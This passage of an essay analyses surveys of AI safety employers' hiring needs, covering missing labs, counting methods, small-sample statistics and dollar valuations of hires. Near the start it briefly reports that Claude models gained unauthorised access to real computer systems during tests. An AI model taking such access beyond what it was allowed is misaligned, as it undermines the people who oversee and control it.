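The missing employers, who account for a tenth or a quarter of the workforce, probably don't want the same people as other employers or find them in the same way, so leaving them out could distort the results. MATS distinguishes two kinds of safety job at the labs. Researchers explore new ideas, while implementers build those ideas into products and must, for example, reduce harmful output without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs fill the implementation jobs largely from their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. MATS adds that nobody can study this work outside a lab. A lab may therefore be very short of implementers and still have no use for a newcomer who retrained after reading about the shortage.

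A large example came in 2026, when Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That is more people than Glass.ai had found in all of Anthropic's safety work, though much of their work will be ordinary computer security and not AI safety in the narrow sense. Fortune (2026) reports that the moves began in April, so they were not simply a reaction to Anthropic's disclosures in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on 31 August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* calls the moves secondments, which suggests that some of the engineers may go back.

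A survey could easily have missed this demand. If an organiser had asked Anthropic in May which posts it was struggling to fill, a manager could truthfully have left out security engineers, because product staff were already moving into security. If asked instead which skills the company needed more of, the same manager might have put security first. The move may even have created vacancies under other job titles, if the product teams advertised for replacements.

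Job advertisements provide evidence about labs' hiring without anyone having to answer a questionnaire. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job listings. Zurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the positions at labs required information security skills, so labs were also looking outside the company for people with those skills. But Epoch AI cautions that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Advertisements also leave out every post that a company fills from within. They are much more useful for finding out what labs want from outside applicants, which is what most job seekers need to know, than for estimating labs' total need for staff.

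Some employers want to hire more people but aren't allowed to. According to MATS, internal headcount rules kept some of the larger, established organisations from growing, although they clearly had the capacity. Most other employers in those interviews had too few senior people to supervise new staff. A survey that records both groups as "short of researchers" hides this difference, which matters because training more supervisors would help only the second group.

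University hiring depends on grants and doctoral places. A professor usually needs a grant to take on a postdoctoral researcher, and doctoral students, whom most departments admit once a year, do much of the work. Research may go slowly for lack of people even when a professor has excellent applicants, because the shortage is of funds and places. Academics also want somewhat different researchers. The academics yams and colleagues interviewed mostly asked for people who get through experiments quickly, as the labs did. But they valued "Connectors", who link experiments to theory and develop new lines of research, more than labs or small organisations did. They also cared more about connecting work on today's models to the older literature on AI.

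Governments can restrict who may apply. Some public posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and others a particular qualification such as a law degree, as Zurek notes. The job may also require living in Washington or Brussels. A government office can therefore have hundreds of able applicants and still be short of eligible ones. Such eligibility rules may explain a 2025 finding that employers struggled to find European citizens who know AI safety. Citizenship matters for posts in European institutions, and the EU's AI Office has about 50 people on the 2025 staff list. This is only a guess, because 80,000 Hours does not say which employers gave that answer.

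Zurek found almost no public information on hiring needs in policy and governance. She also warns that most sections of her review rely heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. Recent accounts of the field's shortages may agree partly because some of them draw on the same interviews.

### Counting organisations and counting jobs

Even a survey that reached every employer could rank scarce skills differently depending on whether it counted employers or jobs, because a lab with 80 safety staff and a nonprofit with ten are each one employer. The numbers below are invented, though the split of jobs is close to the last row of the table above. Each employer names the skills it finds scarce, and can name both engineers and generalists (the people who run programmes and operations).

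| Type (invented numbers) | Employers | Jobs at each | Name engineers | Name generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and small firms | 60 | 10 | 12 | 36 |
| University groups | 12 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Government bodies | 4 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Labs | 4 | 80 | 4 | 0 |

Counted by organisation, 20 of the 80 employers are short of engineers and 40 are short of generalists, so generalists win by 50 per cent to 25. To count by job, one multiplies the number of employers that name a skill by the number of jobs at each. For engineers this gives 120 + 45 + 25 + 320 = 510 of 1,200 jobs, or 43 per cent. For generalists it gives 360 + 45 + 25 = 430, or 36 per cent, and the order has reversed. (These are the shares of jobs at employers that name the skill. Most of the jobs at a lab that is short of engineers may be for something else, and finding out how many are for engineers would require asking each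 employer for a number.)

The reversal depends on the uncertain number of safety jobs at the labs. If each lab has only 25, which lowers the labs' share to one-tenth, as in the 2025 list, engineers fall to 30 per cent and generalists rise to first place with 44 per cent.

A job seeker has reason to prefer a third count, of vacancies open to outsiders. Suppose that over the next year each nonprofit and each university group opens two such vacancies, each government body opens four, and each lab fills 20 posts, half of them with its own staff.

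| What is counted | Engineers scarce | Generalists scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 25% | 50% |
| Jobs | 43% | 36% |
| Jobs, if each lab has only 25 | 30% | 44% |
| Vacancies open to outsiders | 37% | 41% |
| Jobs, if no lab takes part | 22% | 49% |

Weighting answers by size, as 80,000 Hours did with budgets for some of its 2017 answers, cannot correct for labs that never answered. Without the labs, counting by job gives almost the same figure for engineers in the last row of this table (22 per cent) as counting each of the other 76 organisations once (21 per cent).

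No one count suits every reader. A count of vacancies, preferably at employers they would consider, is more useful to someone deciding what to learn. An organisation that plans to train people for the whole field has more reason to count all jobs, since a lab that takes engineers from its product teams may later have to replace them. A consultant who wants to know how many clients might need help with operations would count organisations. The surveys mostly count the people who answered, which suits none of these purposes.

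### A lab employee's answer is not the lab's answer

Inviting lab employees would help, but one employee cannot represent a company with thousands of staff. When a questionnaire asks what "your organisation" will need, the director of a ten-person nonprofit knows what the question refers to, but a researcher at DeepMind could be thinking of their own team, all the safety teams or the whole company. The organiser could not tell which from the answer.

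A disagreement over the first MATS report shows how much hiring needs depend on the team. In it, yams and colleagues concluded that safety teams at labs wanted experienced experimenters above all. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, replied that managers were "the most important role our team is hiring for right now". The same person thought the report undervalued research engineers, and said one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible without them.

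yams replied that the comment concerned a single organisation and did not conflict with the report. One new manager makes room for five to ten more experimenters, so a team can want a manager most urgently and still need more experimenters in total. That is a good answer to the question of how many people MATS should train, which is what the report was for. It is less helpful to a reader who took "Iterators > Amplifiers" in the report's table (experimenters before managers and communicators) to mean that a lab would hire an experimenter sooner. Both accounts could be accurate, and since MATS had promised its interviewees anonymity, nobody outside can check how many lab teams it had talked to.

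The number of researchers an employee wants can also differ from the number the company has decided to hire. The leader of a safety team might want ten more researchers, while the company has approved two and plans to fill both posts internally. Ten, two and zero could then each be a correct answer, depending on the question. The employee may not know the last two numbers or may not be free to disclose them, and labs that will not tell a journalist how many safety staff they have are unlikely to let staff share hiring plans. Survey organisers can reduce the confusion by asking lab employees which team they are answering for, how many posts the company has approved, and how many of those are open to outsiders. Surveying two or three people from different teams at the same lab would also show whether their answers agree.

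### When to leave the labs out

A survey without labs is better for readers who will apply only to nonprofits, perhaps because they think that working at a lab speeds up the technology they are worried about. Their target population is nonprofit employers, and adding labs would make the results less representative of it. In the invented example, 60 per cent of the nonprofits and small firms are short of generalists and 20 per cent are short of engineers. These readers need that comparison, and every row of the results table understates the gap between the two. BlueDot Impact's article on small organisations has a similarly narrow scope, which does no harm as long as readers don't apply its findings to OpenAI.

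Labs still affect such readers indirectly, because they compete with nonprofits for the same people. If labs hire many experienced researchers, nonprofits will find it harder to fill senior posts. The nonprofits' answers should reflect that, so a survey can measure their shortage without asking the labs, even if it cannot show where the candidates went.

Leaving labs out is a mistake when the conclusion covers the whole field or when the reader hopes to work at a lab. With enough answers, organisers can serve both audiences by publishing separate results for each type of employer, as yams and colleagues did in 2024. They found that labs and organisations with fewer than ten staff put experimenters first, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff put managers and communicators first. A single average would have hidden this difference, which matters to good managers looking for a job.

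## What a few dozen answers can show

The largest of these surveys had 38 respondents, so separating the results by type of employer would leave only a handful of answers in each group. People mostly read the results as rankings of skills, and establishing a ranking takes more answers than one might expect.

### Which ranks to trust

In 2018 80,000 Hours asked leaders, mostly of EA organisations, which kinds of talent their own organisation would need more of. Operations and management got 20 ticks each, generalist researchers 19 and machine learning expertise 11. Other people from similar organisations would have ticked somewhat different boxes. The usual way to allow for this is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples. If *x* of *n* people tick a box and *p* = *x*/*n*, a version that suits small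 samples has these two ends:

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For 20 out of 37, this gives 38 to 69 per cent. Some of the 37 may not have answered this question, but at least 31 did, because the ticks for "my org" in the table add up to 183 and each person could tick at most six.

| Needed by own organisation | Ticks | Interval if 37 answered | Interval if 31 answered |
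|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 20 | 38–69% | 47–79% |
| Generalist researchers | 19 | 36–67% | 44–76% |
| Machine learning expertise | 11 | 17–46% | 21–53% |
| Government and policy experts | 7 | 9–34% | 11–40% |
| Philosophers | 2 | 1–18% | 2–21% |

These answers can't show whether operations staff or generalist researchers were scarcer, since one more tick would have made them equal. It is harder to judge whether operations staff were scarcer than machine learning experts. Their intervals overlap, but comparing intervals is a test for two separate groups, and here the same people could tick both boxes. Only those who ticked one box and not the other provide evidence about the order. If all 11 people who wanted machine learning expertise also wanted operations staff, then nine wanted only operations staff and nobody wanted only machine learning. Nine coin tosses all land the same way about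 once in 256 attempts, so luck would be a poor explanation. If nobody ticked both, the split is 20 to 11, and 31 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 15 per cent of the time. 80,000 Hours could settle the matter by publishing how many people ticked both, without identifying anyone.

Operations is ahead of policy experts however many respondents ticked both, because even in the least favourable case luck would produce such a gap only 2 per cent of the time. Operations and management are also ahead of all 17 skills that got eight ticks or fewer, since by the same test luck would produce those gaps less than 4 per cent of the time. The table therefore supports a leading group, a few skills in the middle and a long tail, but not 23 separate ranks.

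Dividing so few answers into groups makes them even less reliable. In 2023, CEA compared the governance and technical experts among its 19 respondents, and warned that the differences might not mean much. Three people did both kinds of work, which leaves eight in each group. Even an apparently deep split, with six people in one group and two in the other agreeing with a statement, would arise by chance alone about 13 per cent of the time.

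In its 2025 newsletter, 80,000 Hours listed in order, but without counts, six training programmes that respondents had mentioned more than once, with BlueDot's courses first and the Pivotal fellowship last. If the first had six mentions among the 38 respondents and the last had two, the intervals would overlap, at 7 to 30 per cent and 1 to 17 per cent. A leader who did not mention a programme may also not have thought of it. The list is decent evidence that more than one leader rates each of the six, but it does not justify choosing the first over the fourth.

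### When most of the list has answered

These intervals assume a random sample from a large population. The 37 respondents of 2018 were volunteers from a list of 55. If the question is only what those 55 people think, the interval is too wide, because two thirds of them have already answered. The finite-population correction deals with this by multiplying the margin of error by

√((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))

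where *N* is the size of the population. With *N* = 55 and *n* = 37 the factor is √(18/54), or 0.58, which shrinks a margin of 16 points to 9. It falls to zero once everyone has answered. For a population of 1,000 it would be 0.98 and make almost no difference.

The correction narrows only the sampling error, and it is valid only if the 18 people who didn't reply were a random part of the 55. The share for the whole list could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the 18 needed operations staff, to 69 per cent, if all of them did. This range is slightly wider than the interval before the correction. The correction also doesn't account for employers who were never on the list. It shouldn't be used for conclusions about AI safety employers in general, because their population is much larger than 55.

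### Colleagues who answer the same question

Of the 37 people, 32 came from 20 named organisations. Four of them worked at Open Philanthropy and three at 80,000 Hours itself. Two colleagues asked what their organisation needs are describing the same employer, so the second answer adds less than an answer from somewhere else would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

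Here *ρ* is the correlation between colleagues' answers, which is 0 if they agree no more than strangers do and 1 if they always agree, and *m* is the number of respondents per organisation. When that number varies, a good approximation for *m* is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of respondents. If the five people listed as "other" count as separate organisations, *m* is 69 ÷ 37, or 1.9. If we guess that *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 1.4. The 37 answers are then equivalent to 26 independent ones, and the interval for operations widens from 38–69 to 36–71 per cent.

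The true *ρ* is unknown because the answers are anonymous. It is probably higher for questions about "my organisation" than for questions about the whole movement, where colleagues can disagree more freely. If colleagues always agreed, 37 answers would give about as much information as 20 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to average colleagues' answers and count each organisation once. Rethink Priorities did this in 2024 for a question about how much more money organisations could use well in the following year. The total was $86.25 million and the mean was $7,840,909. Dividing the total by the mean shows that the survey's 25 respondents supplied figures for 11 organisations.

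### One answer near $100 million

In a small survey, one respondent can add at most one to the count for a tick-box option, but can greatly change the mean of answers given in dollars. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked how much compensation an organisation would need to go without a recent senior hire for three years. The mean answer was $7.6 million and the median was $1.0 million. Removing one answer lowered the mean to $3.6 million.

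The size of that answer can be calculated from the other figures. A later table gives the number of answers as 24, so all the answers total about $182 million (24 × 7.6), and the other 23 total about $83 million (23 × 3.6). The excluded respondent must therefore have written something close to $100 million, more than the other 23 combined. 80,000 Hours established that the answer was not an error and reported the mean with and without it. Reporting both was right, because being large doesn't make an answer wrong, but including this one lets one person determine the result.

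When 80,000 Hours repeated the question in 2018, it gave the 2017 mean for senior hires as $8.2 million, not $7.6 million, and the mean for junior hires as $1.3 million, not $1.2 million. The two articles may have counted different numbers of respondents. For senior hires, 26 answers averaging $7.6 million have almost the same total as 24 averaging $8.2 million. For junior hires, 25 answers averaging $1.2 million have almost the same total as 23 averaging $1.3 million. If so, the extreme answer was nearer $108 million. Whatever the reason for the difference, anyone who quotes a 2017 mean should say which article it comes from.

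80,000 Hours also published an average weighted by budget. An organisation with 20 per cent of the combined budget got 20 per cent of the weight, split between its respondents. If only one of them answered a question, that person's answer carried the full 20 per cent. Weighting answers this unequally can undo much of the benefit of asking more people. The effective number of answers is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one person has 20 per cent of the weight and 23 others share the rest equally, the effective number is about 15 instead of 24.

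For senior hires, the weighted mean was $12.8 million with the extreme answer of $100 million and $4.1 million without it. Weighting raised the mean of the other answers only slightly, from $3.6 million to $4.1 million, but it roughly doubled the influence of the extreme one. That answer had a weight of one twenty-fourth, or 4 per cent, in the simple mean, and must have had about 9 per cent in the weighted mean to raise it from $4.1 million to $12.8 million. 80,000 Hours dropped the weighting in 2018 because it had taken more time than any other part of the analysis and had seldom changed the results much.

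One extreme answer has little effect on a median, but a small sample can still give a median far from the true one. The 2018 median for a senior hire was $3 million, from 27 answers. A randomly chosen answer is equally likely to be above or below the true median, so the coin-toss calculation applies again. In 27 tosses, the chance of seven or fewer heads is about 1 per cent, and the same is true of tails. The true median therefore lies between the 8th-lowest and 20th-lowest answers in 98 per cent of samples. (The next narrower range, from the 9th to the 19th, falls just short of 95 per cent.) Nine of the 27 people gave $10 million or more, so the 20th answer is at least $10 million. The 8th answer is unpublished, but it must be between $380,000, the tenth percentile, and $3 million.

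80,000 Hours called the 2018 answers "very similar" to those of 2017. The mean had fallen slightly, from $8.2 million to $7.4 million, while the median had tripled. With data this scattered, both changes could occur even if the group's views had hardly changed, and a reader who saw only one figure would have been misled about the other. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) made a weaker claim, which the data support better. It took the figures as evidence that leaders value recent hires very highly, plausibly above a six-figure donation each year, and said that the precise numbers were not reliable enough for job seekers or funders to act on.

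### Means and medians

Rethink Priorities nevertheless led with means in 2024, and gave the best argument for them. Anyone estimating the total value of all the hires, or the average result of an effort to find more, has to include the rare hire of enormous value, and a median ignores how large the large answers are. For example, the median organisation could use $5 million in extra funding. Multiplying that by the 11 organisations gives $55 million, well short of the $86 million they had asked for in total.

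Rethink Priorities left out one very high answer there too, but for a better reason than its size. The respondent planned to pass the money on to other organisations, some of which might also have been in the survey, so including the answer could have counted the same need twice.

The argument for using means applies to the value of hires only if the largest answers are accurate. A director can look up a funding request in a budget but has to guess the value of a hire, and the answers in 2024 typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, one person who misplaces a zero or reads the question differently can affect the mean more than a dozen careful respondents. Rethink Priorities' mean for the advantage of the best senior applicant over the second best was $455,278, but perhaps only the first digit deserves some trust.

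The mean answer can differ from the mean value of a hire if some organisations hire more often than others. Suppose one organisation values a hire at $20 million and makes one a year, while ten others each value a hire at $1 million and make five a year. The mean answer is $2.7 million, but the 51 hires are worth an average of $1.4 million each. To estimate total value, the organiser would also need to ask how many hires each organisation makes, and weight its answer by that number.

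Rethink Priorities warned that a mean can far exceed the value of a typical hire, but its own example uses the mean for a "typical" junior employee. It suggested that a project that brings one such employee a year into the movement, who would not have come otherwise, might warrant a budget of $2 million. The mean would suit a project whose recruits are spread evenly over all the organisations surveyed, including those that gave the highest answers, but a project that reliably finds ordinary recruits should use the median.

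The median is also more useful to job seekers, since they are choosing one job and will most likely end up at a typical employer. The figure for the specific employer is better still, and a reader of the 2024 survey suggested that people deciding between a job and donating should ask the recruiter for it.

### The same result a year later

80,000 Hours gained confidence because its 2017 and 2018 results were similar. How much it should have gained depends on how many of the same people answered both times. It did not publish that number, but 16 of the 20 organisations named in 2018 had also taken part in 2017, and those 16 supplied 28 of the 37 respondents. Similarly, in 2019, 23 of the 33 respondents to the *EA Leaders Forum* survey came from ten organisations that had taken part in both earlier rounds.

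Suppose that a fraction *o* of respondents answer both times, and that the correlation between a person's first and second answer is *c*. Two surveys of *n* people are then worth

2*n* ÷ (1 + *oc*)

independent answers. If three quarters of the 37 took part twice with a correlation of 0.8, both plausible guesses, the two rounds together are worth 46 answers and not 74. The second round would have added nine.

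Even that may be generous, because the second round was not independent of the first in another way. The 2017 results were public, so some leaders in 2018 may have been repeating what the leaders of 2017 had said. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that reading the results might have primed respondents, and wrote that figures of this size had been "widely discussed and largely accepted" in the meantime.

When the same people answer in both years, change is easier to measure, because comparing each person with their own earlier answer cancels out differences between people. This requires the organiser to link the two answers, and none of these surveys reports having done so. Organisers compare totals instead, and in small groups only large changes show up. If a survey asks a new group of 25 people each year, and their answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a real shift has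 to reach about 1.2 points before a standard test will detect it four times out of five. Rethink Priorities made the same point about its comparison of 2023 with 2024, so the apparent stability of most attitudes to AI safety between those years is weak evidence that they did not change.

80,000 Hours' conclusion that the main needs were stable is based on surveys ten months apart, a short time compared with a career. Some needs also seemed to change, as demand for operations staff jumped and demand for web developers fell from significant in 2016 to low in both later rounds.

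### What interviews can establish

Interviews require fewer people than questionnaires to find out whether a need exists, because one credible employer with an unfilled post is enough to show that it does. The chance of hearing about a need at least once in *n* random interviews is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, where *s* is the share of employers who have it and would mention it.

| Share of employers with the need | 4 interviews | 23 interviews | 31 interviews |
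|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 69% | 80% |
| 10% | 34% | 91% | 96% |
| 25% | 68% | over 99% | over 99% |

The two MATS rounds, with 31 and 23 interviews, were thus large enough to turn up most needs that are at all common among the employers MATS could reach. Qualitative researchers use the term saturation for the point at which further interviews bring no new themes. A common rule of thumb puts it at about a dozen interviews for a narrow question and a fairly uniform group, and higher for a mixed one. The 2025 group was very mixed, covering six categories of organisation, from funders to government bodies. That makes about four interviews per category, with fewer in governance than in technical work. As the first column of the table shows, four interviews would miss a need shared by a quarter of government bodies about one time in three. MATS could make its next round more convincing by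 reporting how many new themes the last five interviews in each category produced. Even then, saturation would only mean that more interviews with the same kind of people would add nothing new.

Interviews are most useful for learning employers' reasons. yams and colleagues began their 2024 round to check a common claim in the field, that AI safety lacks research leaders above all, and found it partly true. Most small organisations form around a founder's ideas and have plenty to work on, so the claim fits mainly mid-sized ones that need more research leaders. The need for managers appeared as organisations approached 20 staff, since smaller ones were short of money and usually had founders who could manage. A tick-box question would not have revealed these reasons, or how many people of each kind employers wanted. According to yams, many interviewees asked for something like 50 experimenters,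 ten managers for them and only one or two people to develop new research directions.

The MATS interviews cannot establish how common a need is, partly because the samples are small and partly because MATS reports results in words rather than counts. According to yams and colleagues, "most" organisations wanted experimenters, "nearly every" one expected to benefit from managers and "few" wanted people with new research directions. In 2025 MATS reported that a majority of the technical organisations it interviewed expected people with new research directions to become more valuable within two years, but it did not say how many technical organisations there were. If there were 15, a majority could be anything from 8 to 15. The 95 per cent interval would run from 30 to 75 per cent for 8 and from 80 to 100 per cent for 15, so if the count was 8, most such organisations might not expect this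 change.

Retelling has made the interviews sound more rigorous. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS had identified the field's needs by "surveying" 31 leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety labs. The original report describes a synthesis of conversations with a wider mix of people, including funders, social scientists and policy experts.

Interviewers can make up for small numbers by checking whether what they heard proves true. A reader of the 2025 report asked how well the 2024 one had held up. The author replied that MATS "didn't expressly assess" this. He thought the types of researcher were still a useful division but that demand was shifting between them, and that such predictions are "directionally correct, but subject to change". Almost any outcome would fit that answer. The 2024 report also offered little to test, because its interviewees'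 predictions did not consistently agree. The 2025 forecast is more definite and can be checked at the end of 2027. To test it, MATS could ask the same organisations how many people of each type they hired in 2025 and in 2027, and see whether the share of those with new research directions rose.

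## What the money questions asked

Survey organisers asked leaders what a hire is worth in dollars, but the meaning of the question changed from one survey to the next, and collecting more answers cannot fix that. In 2018 the median leader would have wanted $3 million to make up for losing a senior hire. In 2024 leaders answered two different questions about senior hires within the same half hour, and their answers averaged $455,278 for one and $7.3 million for the other. These figures describe EA organisations in general, and only a few of the respondents worked on AI safety.

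A hire's value is the difference between two situations, one with the person in the job and one without. The situation without them is the *counterfactual*, and leaders who imagine different counterfactuals are pricing different things. 80,000 Hours set out the sum in a 2019 recap. A person's value-add is the extra good the organisation does because of them, minus their salary, minus what their managers could have done with the time, minus any other costs, such as harm to the culture. If somebody else would have taken the job, one subtracts that person's value-add too. The fair compensation for losing the hire is then

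compensation = (value-add of the hire − value-add of whoever takes their place) ÷ good done by an extra dollar

An empty position has a value-add of zero. The division is needed because money makes up for a loss only to the extent that the recipient can do something useful with it.

### A late arrival and a departure

80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2017 to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money would have made them indifferent to that person "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for three more years. In 2018 it asked how much money they would need as compensation for the person "having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three years.

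In the 2017 version the hire arrives late, while in the 2018 version the hire leaves. Suppose a researcher who joined a year ago added $50,000 in the first year, while still learning, and adds $200,000 in every later year. The organisation would lose the researcher's first three years in the 2017 version, worth $450,000, and the three years from now in the 2018 version, worth $600,000. A leader who read both questions literally and expected nobody to fill the gap would therefore name a sum one third higher in 2018 for the same person.

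Neither version specified whether anybody would fill the gap, so it was unclear whether answers should account for *replaceability*, the degree to which the next-best candidate would have done the same work. 80,000 Hours assumed in both years that they did, telling readers that an organisation would not pay much extra for someone only marginally better than the person it could otherwise hire. In 2024, Rethink Priorities gave the lack of any adjustment for replaceability as one reason the old figures were so high. Since the organisers read the question in opposite ways, the respondents probably did too.

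The words "or anyone" rule out the person doing equally good work elsewhere. That makes the question simpler for a leader who cares about the whole movement, but less useful to a job seeker, who will work somewhere anyway. If a researcher would add $200,000 a year at one organisation and $150,000 at another, choosing the first gains only $50,000 a year, but the answer to the survey question would reflect the full $200,000. A commenter on the Forum thread about 80,000 Hours' recap also argued that three years without any work might ruin a career, in which case a leader could reasonably name a sum that covers most of the good the person would ever have done.

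The median answer for a senior hire rose from $1.0 million in 2017 to $3.0 million in 2018, and for a junior hire from $250,000 to $450,000. The change of wording could explain some of the rise, since a trained employee's next three years are usually worth more than a newcomer's first three. Chance, a partly different group of respondents and the publication of the 2017 results may also have contributed. Tighter funding, on the other hand, may have lowered the 2018 answers. Leaders' average rating of how much a lack of money held their organisation back rose from 1.1 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and an organisation that is shorter of money should accept less of it for the same loss. To isolate the effect of the wording, 80,000 Hours would have had to give each version to a random half of the respondents in the same year.

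Its summaries confused the matter further. The 2018 key findings are about making the right person available "3 years earlier", which is the 2017 question put the other way round. The 2017 key figures are about a hire who disappears for three years, which is closer to the 2018 question. The difference matters because a student who could apply now or after a three-year doctorate needs to know the value of arriving three years earlier, which nobody asked about in 2018.

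### One hire at three prices

In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked leaders to imagine a typical hiring round rather than the loss of an employee. It asked how much compensation they would need to hire their second-choice applicant instead of their first, and how much to leave the job unfilled. It then asked how much money a major EA funder would have to receive for leaders to be indifferent between the movement gaining that money and gaining a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire.

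In the table, V is value-add, A is the hire or first-choice applicant, and B is the second choice. The 2017 and 2018 figures are medians, and the 2024 figures are means.

| Year | What happens without the hire | Difference in value | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A becomes available to anyone only three years later | *V*(A's first three years) − *V*(unspecified stand-in) | $1.0m | $0.25m |
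| 2018 | A stops working for anyone for three years | *V*(A's next three years) − *V*(unspecified stand-in) | $3.0m | $0.45m |
| 2024 | B takes the job | *V*(A) − *V*(B) | $455,278 | $88,737 |
| 2024 | The job stays empty | *V*(A) − 0 | $1,450,000 | $272,222 |
| 2024 | A never joins the movement | *V*(movement with A) − *V*(movement without A) | $7,308,333 | $2,037,500 |

Within the 2024 sample, the highest figure is 16 times the lowest for a senior hire and 23 times the lowest for a junior one. Differences between the questions can produce that spread without any leader changing their mind. Changing the comparison from a second-choice applicant to an empty post multiplies the figure by about three for both kinds of job. Changing it again, to a person who never joins, multiplies the figure by another five for senior hires and seven and a half for junior ones. This second change also brings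 in the rest of the person's career and their work for other employers, and it changes who receives the money.

Anyone reporting a trend can therefore change it by choosing a different 2024 figure. The mean for a senior hire in 2018 was $7.4 million. Comparing that with the 2024 figure for the second-choice applicant suggests that the value of senior staff fell by 94 per cent in six years, while comparing it with the figure for the movement suggests that almost nothing changed. Rethink Priorities warned against the first comparison. The second is no safer, because three years of a current employee's work and a newcomer's lifetime contribution are different quantities, even though their dollar values are similar.

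How much they differ depends on how much more the leaders value early work than later work. In 2018 80,000 Hours asked them to compare their last good hire, arriving when they did, with two equally able people arriving some years later. The median leader was indifferent at a delay of two years, which implies that a hire's value falls by a factor of √2, or 1.41, for each year of delay. At that rate the difference between arriving now and arriving in three years is nearly two thirds of a person's whole value, so a lifetime of work is worth about one and a half times as much as the first three years. For a leader who discounted by 12 per cent a year, near the patient end of the 24 answers, it would be worth three and a half times as much. 80,000 Hours had little confidence in any of these rates. A few respondents had valued the second person less because their organisation had no use for a duplicate,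 which 80,000 Hours had not meant them to consider.

A reader of the 2024 results thought they contradicted each other. He divided the $7.3 million value of a person joining the movement by the $455,278 value of hiring the first choice over the second, and got 16 senior jobs. At ten years per job, that is a career of 161 years. David Moss, one of the survey's two authors, replied that the value of filling the job at all was the better comparison, which gives a plausible five jobs. He added that people may become more valuable after their first job and do good outside their jobs. The reader's division is right if second-choice applicants would otherwise take those 16 jobs, in which case the lifetime figure looks far too high, and Moss's is right if the jobs would stay empty. The reader guessed that, except for a few senior posts, employers would usually hire somebody slightly less qualified,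 and he concluded that the leaders overrated new recruits compared with new money.

### How good is the next-best candidate?

The 2024 answers give a rough estimate of how replaceable hires are. If a senior hire is worth $1,450,000 more than an empty post and $455,278 more than the second choice, the second choice is worth $994,722, or 69 per cent as much as the first. The share is about the same for junior hires. Rethink Priorities noted that even second choices were therefore quite valuable. It added that the median value of a junior second choice, $95,000, might be close to the cost of hiring somebody, so hiring them would often not be worthwhile. This seems to subtract the costs twice, because an organisation that leaves a post empty keeps the salary, and the compensation it needs should already be net of pay. The observation holds only if respondents forgot the salary they would save,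 which some may have done.

80,000 Hours had expected a much steeper drop. In its 2019 recap, it imagined three candidates who each take up a tenth of a manager's time, which it valued at $100,000 a year. All the numbers were illustrative.

| Candidate | Output per year | Less management time | Value-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
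| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces only 36 per cent more than B but is worth five times as much, and C is not worth hiring, although C produces two thirds as much as A. The principle is sound and explains how an employer can value one applicant highly and turn away another who looks nearly as good. The effect is so large because the management cost in the example is almost as high as the output. If the manager's time were worth $50,000, the three would be worth $100,000, $60,000 and $50,000, and A would be less than twice as valuable as B. B is worth 20 per cent of A in the original example, while the leaders of 2024 put the second choice at about 70 per cent of the first, so their typical hiring round seems to have been much less extreme.

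80,000 Hours gave two other reasons to expect large gaps between candidates. First, candidates differ in how much supervision they need as well as in their output, since a trusted employee may need almost none while a bad fit needs a great deal. Second, an organisation that hires only a couple of people a year picks from the extreme end of its applicants, where each candidate differs more from the next. Among 100 people whose heights follow a bell curve, the tallest and second tallest differ by about as much as the 36th and 50th tallest.

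What the loser of the contest does next matters to the movement, though hardly to the employer. Under the survey's announcement on the EA Forum, *Survey of EA org leaders* (80000_Hours, 2018), one commenter imagined that candidate A would generate $500,000 of value a year in a job and candidate B $400,000. To the employer, A's application is worth $100,000 a year. To the movement it is worth

*V*(A) − *V*(B) + what B achieves elsewhere

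If B finds another job that is almost as useful, the total is close to $500,000. If B finds nothing, it is $100,000. The commenter wrote that people in the movement used to assume the first outcome, but he now thought it more likely than not that B would be out of work for a long time or keep an ordinary job and donate a much smaller amount. An answer of $100,000 from the employer is consistent with either case. How much one more applicant adds depends on the job market for the people who come second, which 80,000 Hours had not asked about.

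### Who receives the money

The sums also depend on how useful extra money is to its recipient, which in 2017 and 2018 was the employer. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its recap that an organisation that can raise funds whenever it likes will ask for a huge sum, because it has little use for more money. Such an organisation could pass the money on to others, but 80,000 Hours doubted that respondents had thought of this. If they had not, the high figures might mostly reflect how little the organisations valued further donations.

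The 2017 survey offers a way to gauge the effect. Its median respondent thought that doubling the organisation's funding for three years would let it do 28 per cent more good. An extra dollar would then do about 28 per cent as much good as an existing one, so it would take about $360,000 to make up for a loss equal to $100,000 of ordinary spending. About a tenth of the 18 respondents put the gain at 4 per cent or less, which raises the compensation to at least $2.5 million. These figures are too high for small sums, because the first extra dollars do more good than the last. Easy fundraising may well account for some of the most extreme answers, and it probably inflated the typical one too, but by much less.

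In a 2018 question that named a different payer, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a particular job. Three of the five jobs concerned AI, and the answers for those three are the survey's most direct prices for AI safety staff. However, only 18 people answered, and most of them did not work in AI safety.

| Person able to get a job in | Median | Mean |
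|---|---|---|
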